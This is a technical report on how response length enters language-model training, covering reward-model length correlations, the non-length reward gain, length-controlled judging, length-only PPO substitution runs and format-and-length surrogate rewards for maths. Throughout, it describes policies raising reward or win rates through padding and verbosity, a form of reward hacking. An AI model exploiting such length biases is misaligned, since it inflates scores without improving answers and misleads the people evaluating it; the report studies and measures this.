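# Length penalties and length-only rewards: what they show about verbosity and overthinking in language models

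## Background: how response length enters training, and how it can be tested

A length penalty is a term in a language model's training reward that lowers the score of longer responses. A length-only reward scores a response only by its length. Length is measured in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. Language models often write longer answers and reason at greater length after reinforcement learning, but the added length alone does not show whether the model got better, more long-winded, or both. To investigate, researchers change how the reward treats length, for example by adding a length penalty or rewarding only length, then train the model again and see what happens to quality.

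### Training on human preferences

Pretraining teaches a model to continue text, not to answer a question and stop. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B Base's continuation of "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush, then goes on to executive orders, a gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answers in two sentences. Training after pretraining can therefore shorten responses as well as lengthen them. The lengthening this report examines happens late in training, during reinforcement learning.

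For chat models, the classic form of that process is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT in three steps.

The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), or training on example responses. Contractors wrote many of the examples, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The resulting SFT model is usually the starting point for reinforcement learning and the baseline for measuring how much longer responses have become. We call the model in training the policy, written π, which is a distribution over responses y to a prompt x.

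In the second step people compare responses. InstructGPT's labelers ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt, each with a label for the preferred response. To these pairs (the preference data) the team fitted a reward model, which gives any response a single score r(x, y). The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

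$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\right)}}$$

The predicted chance that a labeler picks the first response depends only on the difference between the two scores. It is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if the first response scores 1 point higher, and 88% if it scores 2 points higher. Fitting adjusts the reward model until it assigns high probability to the choices the labelers made.

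Length can enter training through preference labels, which record which response won but not why. If the longer response wins more often than not, token count predicts the label, and a reward model can fit the data better by giving longer responses higher scores. The labelers may have wanted the extra detail. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) raises another possibility, that they couldn't judge a complicated answer and mistook length for care. The labels don't distinguish between these explanations. They are also noisy. InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, which leaves many close comparisons that a surface feature such as length could decide. A reward model, judge or training objective has a length bias when it favours longer (or shorter) responses of equal quality.

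The third step is the reinforcement learning itself. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. In most early work that algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far any one update can move the policy. Leaving aside an optional term that mixes in pretraining text, the training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

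The second term is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average of the logarithm over the policy's own responses. It penalises the policy for moving away from the SFT model, and the coefficient β sets the penalty's strength. Ouyang and colleagues added it to keep the policy from over-optimising the reward model. Most of their comparison data came from supervised models, so there is little reason to trust the reward model's scores on text that a supervised model would hardly ever write.

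A made-up example shows how the reward and the KL penalty trade off. Suppose a reward model adds half a point for every 100 extra tokens when quality is equal, so a response with 200 extra tokens gains one point. Suppose also that the policy makes this response about 22,000 times as likely as the SFT model did. The penalty is β times the natural logarithm of that ratio, which is about 10. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses a β of 0.04 for its standard runs, which makes the penalty 0.4, less than the one-point gain. With a β of 0.12, the penalty would be 1.2 and would outweigh the gain.

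### Training on checkable answers

Mathematics and programming allow a different reward, because a program can check the result. *Tulu 3* (2024) named this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The objective is the same as above, including the KL penalty, but a verification function v(x, y) replaces the reward model. In the simplest version, v returns 1 if the checker accepts the final answer and 0 otherwise.

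DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero with two rewards. The first rewarded the model for correct answers. For maths problems, the model put its final answer in a fixed format, such as a box, so that a rule could check it; for programming problems, a compiler ran the code against test cases. The second rewarded it for following a template, which told it to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. The team did not constrain what the model wrote between the reasoning tags, so the reasoning could be as long as the output cap allowed, which was 32,768 tokens for most of the training and twice that at the end.

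The algorithm was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). PPO needs a second network, often about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO does without it. It samples a group of G responses to the same question and uses the group's average as the expectation. The advantage of response i, meaning how much better than expected it scored, is

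$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

A positive advantage makes the response more likely, a negative one less likely. Take a group of 16, the size DeepSeek-AI used, with 4 correct responses and rewards of 1 or 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct response gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If 12 of the 16 are correct, the figures become +0.58 and −1.73: on an easy question a failure weighs more than a success. If all 16 are correct, or all wrong, every numerator is zero and the question teaches nothing. (The denominator is zero too. A small constant keeps it stable, as in the version of GRPO given in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026).)

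This formula does not include length. Correct responses of 300 and 30,000 tokens in the same group receive the same advantage. Length can still affect training indirectly. If the correct responses in a group are longer, making them more likely also makes long responses more likely. The objective in *DeepSeekMath* also gives every token of a response the same advantage, then divides the sum over the tokens by their number. This division does not change the reward, but it gives each token of a longer response less weight in the update.

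DeepSeek-R1, the successor of R1-Zero, went through both kinds of training. In its last stage, DeepSeek-AI combined rule-based rewards for reasoning problems with reward models for general requests. It applied the helpfulness reward model only to the final summary that the user reads, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning before it. To guard against length bias, the team also kept the preferred and rejected responses in the reward model's training data comparable in length overall.

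### Verbosity and overthinking

A reasoning model's output thus has two parts, and surplus length in each has its own name.

Verbosity is length that adds nothing to a response's quality for the reader. For example, a chat model asked what year the Berlin Wall fell might restate the question, answer 1989, add a bulleted list on why the event mattered, and then repeat the year. Ouyang and colleagues listed "long hedging answers to simple questions" among InstructGPT's mistakes. Wang and colleagues name repeated statements, elaborate formatting and empty phrases as typical padding.

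Overthinking is when a model produces reasoning tokens before its answer that do not make the answer more likely to be correct, or make it less likely. The term comes from Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*. For example, a model asked for 15% of 80 gets 12 in its first line. It then repeats the calculation with fractions, adds 10% and 5% as a further check, considers other readings of the question, and finally answers "12". This example shows two of the patterns that Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*: needless backtracking and failure to stop after reaching the correct answer.

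The answer in this second example is two characters long, so it isn't verbose, and a user who sees only the answer would notice nothing except the wait. In other cases, a model hardly reasons and then writes a page of padding. Verbosity and overthinking are also measured differently. Whether an answer is padded depends on what a reader wants, so researchers ask a human or machine judge and report a win rate, the share of prompts on which the judge prefers one model's response to another's. For overthinking on checkable problems, researchers have an answer key and usually measure sample accuracy, the share of individual sampled responses whose answer is correct.

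A token count settles neither question. Lambert shows two answers to someone who wants to sleep better. One is a single sentence recommending a regular bedtime, no caffeine late in the day, and a quiet, dark bedroom. The other is several times as long and adds advice, such as getting morning light, getting up for a while when sleep will not come, and seeing a clinician if the trouble persists. It also has an unnecessary heading and a closing rule that mostly repeats earlier lines. The longer answer contains both information and padding, and its token count does not show how much of each. Singhal and colleagues also acknowledge at the outset that length may be a legitimate thing to optimise for, since it may go with more information.

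The difficulty is, if anything, worse with reasoning. Hu and colleagues note that more computation at answer time generally improves results, so a long chain of reasoning may be what led to the answer. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) describes overthinking as using thought tokens that bring little or no gain, yet starts from a working definition based on generation length. Length is easy to count, but counting it doesn't distinguish a check that caught a mistake from one made when there was no mistake. Long reasoning can even be a symptom of the opposite fault. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) describes "underthinking", in which models working on hard maths problems drop a promising line too early and start another. Every fresh start adds tokens, so the transcript becomes long even though no single idea in it was developed enough.

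### Three kinds of test

Three kinds of experiment alter the training to try to find out how good the responses would have been at a different length, with everything else the same.

In a substitution test, researchers replace the learned reward with one based only on length. They keep the SFT model, the prompts, the algorithm and preferably the KL penalty the same, then compare the resulting policy with one trained on the ordinary reward. If the test worked perfectly and the length-only policy did just as well, this would show that pressure towards length is enough to produce the gains. It would not show that ordinary training produced them that way, since two different rewards can lead to the same win rate. The gains could still be real, because a policy under pressure to write more, and under a KL penalty that discourages gibberish, may well add useful content.

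In the opposite test, researchers keep the ordinary reward but remove the influence of length on it, to see whether the gains survive. They can balance the preference data so that longer responses do not win more often, change how the reward model learns, or hold length down during reinforcement learning. If the removal were perfect, the gains that disappeared would be the ones that depended on length. Perfect removal is difficult because shortening a response usually cuts some of its content too, so a loss after removal may be a loss of information. Success at one stage of training also helps to locate where the pressure towards length came from.

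The results of the two tests have to be interpreted together. Suppose RLHF raises a model's win rate against its SFT starting point from 50% to 60%, and a length-only reward also reaches 60%. If removing length brings the win rate back to 50%, length accounts for the whole gain. If the win rate stays at 60%, either length or the other features in the reward can produce the gain, and the substitution result alone would have been misleading.

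The third kind of test is a sweep. Instead of switching length on or off, researchers put a price on it and vary the price. For a reasoning model a simple version of the reward is

$$R(x,y) = v(x,y) - \alpha\,|y|$$

where |y| is the number of tokens and α the strength of the penalty. They train one policy at each of several values of α, starting from zero, and plot accuracy against average length. The strength matters a great deal. At α = 0.0001 a correct response of 12,000 tokens scores −0.2, while a wrong guess of 100 tokens scores −0.01, so on hard problems the penalty pays the policy to give up.

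If every run found the best policy available at its penalty strength, the curve would show how much reasoning tokens contribute to accuracy. A flat stretch next to the unpenalised end would mean that the original policy used tokens that did not improve accuracy, which is overthinking by definition. Accuracy that rises as responses shrink would mean that some of the reasoning did harm, and accuracy that falls from the first cut would mean that the original policy had no surplus tokens. Even then, each point on the curve is a separately trained policy, and a policy trained under a penalty may have learned to reason more compactly. A flat stretch therefore proves that a shorter policy can be just as accurate, but not that deleting the surplus tokens from the original model's reasoning would have left its answers unchanged.

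All three tests also depend on the measure of quality. Reasoning length does not affect a checker that compares final answers, but response length might affect a judge of chat responses. A judge that favors longer responses will credit a length-only policy with gains that no reader would notice, and will give lower scores to a policy that has only stopped padding.

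## Correlation: how closely rewards and judges track length

Researchers can measure how closely the reward follows length in an ordinary training run before they change the reward. Several early RLHF papers reported that responses grew longer and mostly put this down to a quirk of PPO. Singhal and colleagues studied the growth itself, and most of what follows builds on their measurements.

### Reward models

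All their main experiments start from Llama-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, in versions that already had supervised fine-tuning. They run RLHF with PPO on three preference datasets whose labels come from very different places:

- WebGPT has 19,600 comparisons of long answers to open-ended questions, with labels from human annotators.
- Stack has pairs of answers from the StackExchange technical forums, of which they use 100,000. The answer with more upvotes counts as preferred.
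- RLCD has 40,000 pairs of assistant replies and no human labels. A language model wrote both replies, one of them under an instruction such as "generate unhelpful outputs", and that one counts as rejected.

They measured quality with a panel of 12 simulated annotators, built on OpenAI models, which compared responses to 500 held-out prompts per dataset. They warn that the panel may itself have a length bias, and they put more weight on other measurements.

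| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length before PPO (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average response length after PPO (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Pairs in which the longer response is the preferred one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Pairs in which the reward model picks the preferred response | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of reward with length, within a prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

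The third row is also the accuracy of always picking the longer response. On WebGPT, a 7-billion-parameter reward model beats that rule by less than six percentage points.

For the last row, Singhal and colleagues took eight responses to each prompt, calculated the Pearson correlation between length and reward among the eight, and averaged the correlations over prompts. (A Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation.) Some questions need long answers, so a correlation across all prompts would mix differences between questions with differences between responses. The correlation within a prompt is more relevant to training, because a policy doesn't control its prompts and learns only which responses to a given prompt score better.

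The labels in the table favour longer responses only slightly, yet the correlations are strong. WebGPT has the weakest imbalance but the strongest correlation.

A correlation measures how consistently scores go up with length, not how far they go up. If a reward model learned only that the longer response wins 55.7% of the time in WebGPT, it would score the longer response only 0.23 points higher under the Bradley-Terry model, but nothing except length would affect its scores. A weak preference for length can therefore largely determine a reward model's scores when the model has learned little else.

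Singhal and colleagues trained reward models for five passes through the data and recorded, for every training pair, the score of the preferred response minus the score of the rejected one. They call this difference the model's confidence. For most pairs it stayed near zero and hardly changed, so the model did barely better than chance on them. They then grouped the pairs by average confidence and checked how often the longer response was the preferred one in each group. That share rose with confidence surprisingly regularly. The preferred response was usually the longer one in pairs the model got confidently right and the shorter one in pairs it got confidently wrong, where it had scored the longer response higher.

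Their explanation is that the reward model cannot learn what makes most of the preferred responses better, so a few easy pairs, in which the longer response is preferred, have a disproportionate effect on its training.

The grouping alone doesn't prove this, because any reward model that scores by length, for whatever reason, will be most confident where the lengths differ most. Two further results give it some support. When the researchers dropped the near-zero pairs from RLCD and trained on the rest, the pattern of confidence kept its shape, as expected if the few remaining pairs were enough for the model to learn the length rule. And on RLCD the correlation was still 0.62 after they balanced the data so that longer responses no longer won more often, so a surplus of longer winners is evidently not the whole cause. The size of the reward model doesn't seem to be the main obstacle either,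 since one built on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 was only slightly more accurate.

### How much of the reward gain comes from length

With a correlation of 0.72, a policy could raise its reward just by writing more. Whether PPO actually did so is a separate question, and Singhal and colleagues approached it by comparing responses of similar length. They sorted the outputs of the SFT model and the PPO policy into buckets 20 tokens wide. In each bucket b they took the difference between the two average rewards, then averaged these differences, weighting each bucket by the number of outputs n in it from both models together:

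$$\text{NRG} = \frac{\sum_b n_b \left(\bar{r}_b^{\text{PPO}} - \bar{r}_b^{\text{SFT}}\right)}{\sum_b n_b}$$

The paper calls this the non-length reward gain (NRG). Dividing it by the total gain gives the share of the improvement that does not come from longer responses.

As a made-up example with two length buckets, suppose 80% of the SFT model's outputs are short, with a reward of 0, and 20% are long, with a reward of 1. After PPO, 20% are short, with a reward of 0.1, and 80% are long, with a reward of 1.1. The average reward rises from 0.20 to 0.90, a gain of 0.70, but the gain within each bucket is only 0.10. The non-length share is therefore 0.10 out of 0.70, or about 14%. The other 0.60 comes from the 60% of outputs that moved from the short bucket to the long one.

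Non-length gain made up 2.0% of the total gain on WebGPT (about 0.02 out of 0.82), 53.4% on Stack and 27.2% on RLCD.

The WebGPT figure is less precise than it looks because PPO more than doubled the average length there, leaving few buckets with outputs from both models to compare. Singhal and colleagues therefore also trained a version with a stronger KL penalty (a coefficient of 0.12 instead of 0.04), which kept the average at 120 tokens. In this version, the non-length share of the reward gain on WebGPT rose to 15.1%, but the total gain shrank to 0.20. The non-length share fell to 19.1% on RLCD and was 56.5% on Stack. Length accounts for most of the reward gain on WebGPT and RLCD in both versions.

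The Stack results are harder to interpret. Technical answers may give a reward model more to judge by than length. But the SFT model's answers on Stack were already close to the output cap, so the policy had little room to gain reward by writing more. Singhal and colleagues mention both explanations, and their results don't distinguish between them.

Sometimes the lengths overlap too little for matching to work. In *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency*, the DatologyAI team (2026) compared models that answer questions about images. Their own 4-billion-parameter model wrote about 30 tokens per response, while Qwen3.5-4B, which reasons at length before it answers, wrote 1,284. The two length distributions overlapped by 2.2%, and the team concluded that they could not match this pair on length.

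The non-length gain is also in units of the reward model's score, so it shows how PPO increased the reward but not whether the responses got better. Researchers need a judge to assess that.

### Judges

AlpacaEval, a common test of chat models, uses GPT-4 to compare a model's responses with a fixed set of reference responses. A model can raise its win rate by writing more. In 2024 Dubois and colleagues published length-controlled AlpacaEval, which keeps the same judge but adjusts the win rate afterwards. It uses a regression over all the comparisons to estimate how the judge's choices change with the difference in length between the two responses, and then estimates what the win rate would have been with no difference in length.

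As a much simplified example, suppose a model wins 70% of its comparisons. Its odds of winning are 7 to 3, which is 0.85 in the log-odds that such regressions use. If the regression attributes 0.45 of that to the model's longer responses, the remaining 0.40 corresponds to a win rate of about 60%.

The correction is often smaller than that. In one experiment from *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) generated eight responses per prompt with a Qwen model and let an ordinary reward model choose the best. The chosen responses had a win rate of 74.0% against the plain SFT model, and 70.3% after controlling for length.

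One way to check the adjusted figures is to compare them with Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between two models' answers. The DatologyAI team, summarizing Dubois and colleagues' results, put AlpacaEval's agreement with the Arena at 0.94 before the correction and 0.98 after it. Open models trained with RLHF lost the most from the correction. The closer agreement is decent evidence that GPT-4 gives more weight to length than the Arena's voters do, since otherwise the correction should have reduced the agreement. It doesn't show that the voters ignore length, and if they like long answers too, a benchmark that agrees with them will carry some of that preference.

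The regression also learns its adjustment from all prompts together. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, point out that the effect of length can vary between instructions, so an adjustment that works for a leaderboard may fail on new prompts or when used to choose among several responses to one prompt.

### The bias changes shape and sign

Length bias depends on what the reward model is trained to judge, so one can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed number of points per hundred tokens. Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on labels for harmlessness instead of helpfulness, and the within-prompt correlation between its scores and length was about −0.3. PPO against that reward did not make responses longer. This makes sense, because a short refusal is usually harmless.

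Even where the bias is positive, reward need not rise linearly with length. Zhao and colleagues trained reward models on Anthropic's dataset of human preferences about assistant replies, then trained a small neural network to predict the reward from the number of tokens alone. The predicted reward rose nearly linearly up to about 100 tokens, then more slowly and less steadily between 100 and 200. Beyond 200, they could not distinguish the relation from noise. A penalty that subtracts the same amount for every token would therefore not fit all lengths. If it fits the short responses, it penalizes the long ones for a bonus they never received.

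The same paper shows the bias by comparing a reward model's accuracy when the preferred response is longer with its accuracy when that response is shorter. The preferred response was longer in 58% of the test pairs, the rejected one was longer in 40%, and the two were equal in length in the rest. An ordinary reward model built on Qwen2.5-7B picked the preferred response 80.1% of the time when it was longer and 58.7% of the time when it was shorter. A model about a fifth of the size had almost the same gap.

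Zhao and colleagues' method, FiMi-RM, uses their fitted curve to retrain the reward model so that its scores correlate as little as possible with the curve's predictions. The two accuracies moved to 71.2% and 67.4%, while overall accuracy fell from 70.8% to 69.0%. Some fall is expected because the test labels favour longer responses, which raises the measured accuracy of a reward model with the same bias. When the retrained model chose the best of eight responses, the length-controlled win rate rose from 70.3% to 72.8%, and the average response shrank from 170 tokens to 146.

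By 2026 the correlation between length and reward had turned negative in some reward models, at least in mathematics. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. For each problem they collected a wrong solution (184 words on average), a correct one (171 words), and a padded version of the correct one (477 words). To make the padded version, they asked a language model to rewrite the correct solution at two to three times the length with the same answer. They checked how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the wrong one.

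| Reward model | Concise correct solution beats wrong one | Verbose correct solution beats wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, favors longer solutions. It can't tell right from wrong when solutions are of similar length, and it appears to do well only when the right one is much longer. The four newer models do 7.5 to 25 percentage points worse when the correct solution is padded. It is reasonable to score a padded correct solution below a concise one, but not below a wrong one, as AllenAI-Llama-8B does 44% of the time.

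Fein and colleagues' explanation is that the developers of the newer models seem to have overcorrected when they curated their training data to remove a preference for verbose responses. That's plausible, but an 8-billion-parameter model rewrote the solutions to pad them, and it may have made some of them worse as well as longer.

There is also some evidence that the correlation can be negative without any such curation. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, trained several reward models, including an ordinary Bradley-Terry one, on preferences between maths solutions. Among the preferred solutions in the test set, their comparison models scored longer ones markedly lower. But this comparison is across problems, not within them, which makes length hard to separate from difficulty. Longer solutions tend to belong to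 harder problems, and a reward model may score those solutions lower because its predictions for them are less certain.

Fein and colleagues' other measurements show how much this matters. On RewardBench2, a general benchmark for reward models, they calculated rank correlations between reward and length across all prompts at once. The correlation was 0.61 for DeBERTa and between 0.27 and 0.47 for the newer four models, which alone would suggest that all five favour long responses. They also calculated Pearson correlations within each prompt, as Singhal and colleagues had done, using 64 responses per AlpacaEval prompt. These correlations were 0.17 for DeBERTa and between −0.06 and 0.13 for the newer four. On GSM8K, the newer four models' correlations were all within 0.03 of zero.

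The within-prompt correlations of 0.55 to 0.72 from 2023 come from three datasets and reward models built on one 7-billion-parameter base. The 2026 figures are much lower, so the earlier correlations are not a general property of reward models, though the comparison is rough because the prompts and the policies that wrote the responses differ. A near-zero average correlation also doesn't guarantee that length has no effect on a reward model. The four newer models have near-zero averages on GSM8K but still make errors when someone deliberately triples the length of a correct solution.

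### Padding and information

None of these methods measures whether the extra length is useful. Sample outputs from Singhal and colleagues' WebGPT experiment include one case where it was and one where it wasn't. When asked which of four mixtures a strong magnet will separate, the SFT model answered with paper cups and plastic cups. After PPO, the policy correctly answered with iron nails and aluminium nails and explained why a magnet wouldn't work on the other three. When asked why adults don't roll out of bed, the SFT model gave one sentence about muscle memory. The PPO policy gave a long, rambling paragraph about medical conditions and lifestyle changes, then concluded that it was mostly a matter of choice and comfort.

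When a response moves from a short length bucket to a long one, the non-length reward gain treats the move the same way whatever the extra words contain. If longer answers are more often correct or contain more information, the measure counts the resulting reward as an effect of length, along with any reward for padding. Length-controlled AlpacaEval has the same weakness because its regression can remove some of the credit for quality along with the length bias when better answers also tend to be longer.

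Zhao and colleagues raise a related doubt about their own method, which pushes the correlation between length and reward towards zero. Because people often want extra detail, and sometimes ask for it, the right correlation may be somewhat above zero. Nobody has established how far above, so we can't tell even from a correlation of 0.72 how much of the added length is padding.

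## Substitution: training on length alone

If a reward model's scores mostly follow length, a token count might work just as well as a reward. Singhal and colleagues tested this on all three of their datasets.

### The length-only PPO run

They left the rest of the training setup unchanged, including the KL penalty, and swapped the learned reward for

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{|y|}{L} - 1\right|$$

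where |y| is the number of tokens in the response and L is a target length: 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. The reward peaks at 1 when a response hits the target. It falls in a straight line on either side, to 0 for an empty response or for one twice the target length. Neither the question nor the wording of the answer affects it.

The reward reflects some human judgement, because the researchers chose targets that made responses longer without letting them become too long. On WebGPT, the target was the longest response the policy could write during training, so the reward rose with every token. A typical SFT response of 100 tokens scores 0.64, so the policy could gain only 0.36 more, whereas ordinary PPO gained 0.82 from the learned reward model on the same dataset. The KL penalty is therefore larger relative to the length reward, which may be why the length-only policy's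 responses grew so much less.

Singhal and colleagues added two controls. In the first, they used no reinforcement learning and instead sampled eight responses per prompt from the SFT model and kept the longest. In the second, they did the length-only run without the KL penalty. The simulated annotators then compared each set of responses with the SFT model's. Each cell gives average length in tokens and win rate.

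| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 100, 50% | 203, 50% | 59, 50% |
| PPO with the learned reward | 230, 58% | 257, 58% | 94, 63% |
| PPO with the length-only reward | 118, 56% | 252, 59% | 98, 64% |
| Longest of eight SFT samples | 141, 48% | 249, 57% | 117, 52% |
| Length-only reward, no KL penalty | 167, 53% | 248, 58% | 163, 51% |

With 500 prompts per dataset, the sampling error on a win rate is about two percentage points. The length-only policy's win rate is always within two points of ordinary PPO's, so the two are practically tied. All the gains over the SFT model's 50% are significant except for the four results between 48% and 53%, which do not differ significantly from it.

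### Are the gains just length?

People often sum up this experiment as "RLHF gains are just length". On WebGPT and RLCD, the table contradicts that.

On WebGPT, the length-only policy writes 118 tokens on average, 18 more than the SFT model and about half as many as ordinary PPO. The longest-of-eight responses are longer, at 141 tokens, and win 48% of the time. On RLCD, the length-only policy wins 64% of the time with 98 tokens, while the controls write 117 and 163 tokens and barely beat the SFT model. If the judge had rewarded only token count, both controls would have beaten the length-only policy, so training on length must have changed the responses in some other way too.

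The summary is more accurate on Stack, where even the untrained longest-of-eight control gets 57%. But these responses average within ten tokens of the 256-token limit, so many of them probably stop mid-answer, and their lengths hardly differ. The Stack result also counts slightly against the learned reward, because more than half of PPO's reward gain there came from something other than length, yet PPO's win rate is no better than that of a policy that never used the reward model.

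Singhal and colleagues attribute the results on the other two datasets to the KL penalty, which is large for repetitive or garbled text. The penalty is smaller when the model adds length by writing a more descriptive answer, because the SFT model might have written that answer too. The evidence for this explanation comes mainly from RLCD, where removing the penalty cut the win rate from 64% to 51%. The drop on WebGPT, from 56% to 53%, could be noise.

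A second attempt with chat models fits this explanation. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) starts from a similar length reward but without a target length. Used alone, this reward led to unwanted repetition, so the final reward also includes a repetition penalty and a measure of relevance to the question. Singhal and colleagues had a weaker safeguard against repetition in their evaluation, since their sampling settings made repeated tokens less likely.

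Another explanation is that PPO makes a policy more consistent under any reward, by concentrating it on fewer kinds of response. A run with random rewards would have tested this, but the controls don't include one.

Two policies with similar win rates can still behave differently. On WebGPT, 58% and 56% correspond to about 290 and 280 wins out of 500. The two policies could share as many as 280 of those wins or as few as 70. The experiment compares each policy only with the SFT model, so we can't tell how much their wins overlap. It does show that a win rate of 58% is weak evidence that a reward model has learned anything subtle about what people want.

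### How much of this is the judge?

The simulated annotators may prefer long answers. They come from *AlpacaFarm* (2023), which reports that they choose the longer of two responses 64% of the time, close to the 62% for people. This similarity doesn't rule out a bias toward length, because neither figure controls for quality.

A simple preference for longer responses in the judge can't explain why the length-only policy beats longer controls, but it could still inflate both PPO policies' win rates over the SFT model. It would probably inflate ordinary PPO's win rate more than the length-only policy's on WebGPT, where ordinary PPO's responses are twice as long. In that case, the learned reward improved quality even less than the tie suggests. The judge may instead favour extra length only as long as the text stays coherent. That would also fit the results, because a length reward with a KL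 penalty produces roughly that kind of text.

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) gives an idea of how large the inflation might be by comparing human and GPT-4 verdicts on concise and detailed responses to the AlpacaEval questions. The detailed responses won 61.6% of the time with people and 65.8% with GPT-4, while the concise ones won 10.8% and 16.0%. GPT-4 gave both kinds a higher win rate than people did, and the difference for detailed responses was only about four points. A bias of that size would still matter here, since the whole gain on WebGPT is six to eight points.

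### Choosing training examples by length

Length can also stand in for quality earlier, when researchers choose examples for supervised fine-tuning. In the best-known test, now mostly of historical interest, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (*Long Is More for Alignment*, 2024) took Alpaca, a dataset of 52,000 instructions with responses from an OpenAI model, and kept the 1,000 examples with the longest responses. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on these and, separately, on LIMA, 1,000 examples that other researchers had curated by hand. On 1,030 new instructions, GPT-4 preferred the longest-examples model 46.3% of the time and the LIMA model 28.3%, and the rest were ties.

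The two models write responses of similar length, so the judge's bias can't explain much of this gap. Long training examples can't be the whole explanation either, because LIMA's are more than twice as long as the Alpaca examples that beat them. Length seems to work as a filter within Alpaca, where one model wrote all the responses and the longer ones are probably more fully worked out. An earlier quality filter would have excluded most of the longest 1,000, because GPT-3.5 scored them 3.5 out of 5 and the filter required 4.5.

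Human evaluators also preferred the model trained on the longest examples, choosing it in 71.0% of 425 judgements over the model trained on all of Alpaca, which writes shorter responses. The researchers told evaluators to ignore length, but it's hard to know whether they did.

The advantage over LIMA also appeared with Mistral-7B, which is from a different model family, but not with the larger Llama-2-13B. After GPT-3.5 rewrote the 1,000 examples, they beat LIMA by 59.9% to 20.2% on average across all three models. However, the rewriting changed style, structure and detail, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of length.

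### Format and length in place of correct answers

In mathematics a checker takes the judge's place. Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, trained models on maths problems with GRPO without using the correct answers. Their reward has two parts. A response earns 1 point for format if it puts a valid mathematical expression in a box. The second part depends on x, the response's length as a fraction of the maximum:

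$$R_{\text{length}}(x) = \begin{cases} 1 - \left(1 - \dfrac{x}{p}\right)^2 & \text{if } x \le p \\[2ex] 1 - 2\left(\dfrac{x-p}{1-p}\right)^2 & \text{if } x > p \end{cases}$$

With the default p of 0.5, the reward rises from 0 for an empty response to 1 at half the maximum length, then drops to −1 at the maximum. A response in the wrong format scores 0 at best, whatever its length.

They compared this reward with a reward for format alone and with an ordinary correctness reward. The figures are average accuracies in percent on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and AMC 2023, which are sets of competition problems.

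| Starting model | Before training | Format only | Format and length | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1 | 41.0 | 43.5 | 43.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6 | 51.6 | 56.8 | 53.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2 | 62.6 | 62.7 | 64.5 |
| OctoThinker-8B (Llama 3.1) | 18.7 | 30.4 | 35.7 | 38.7 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3 | 13.2 | 13.7 | 13.1 |
| Mathstral-7B (Mistral) | 23.6 | 27.7 | 31.8 | 32.9 |

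Xin and colleagues point out that training on format and length together reaches over 90% of the accuracy of training on correctness for every model. That ratio includes the accuracy the models had before training. Training on format and length produces 78% of the improvement from correctness training for the largest Qwen model, 85% for the Llama model and 88% for the Mistral model, which is still a lot for a reward that doesn't depend on the correct answer.

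Most of the gain comes from the format reward, though. Adding the length term to it raises scores by 0.1 to 5.3 points, and no run used the length term alone. Small differences between columns also mean little. AIME has 30 problems and each model attempted each one once, so two AIME problems account for more than half of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's lead over correctness training.

Format matters so much because the starting models can often solve a problem but don't put the answer where a checker can find it. In a separate test on MATH-500, format-only training raised the share of validly boxed answers from 87.3% to 96.3% and accuracy from 61.7% to 70.1%. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports the same effect with correctness rewards: after short GRPO training on grade-school problems, accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 13 percentage points under strict answer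 extraction but only 3 under lenient extraction.

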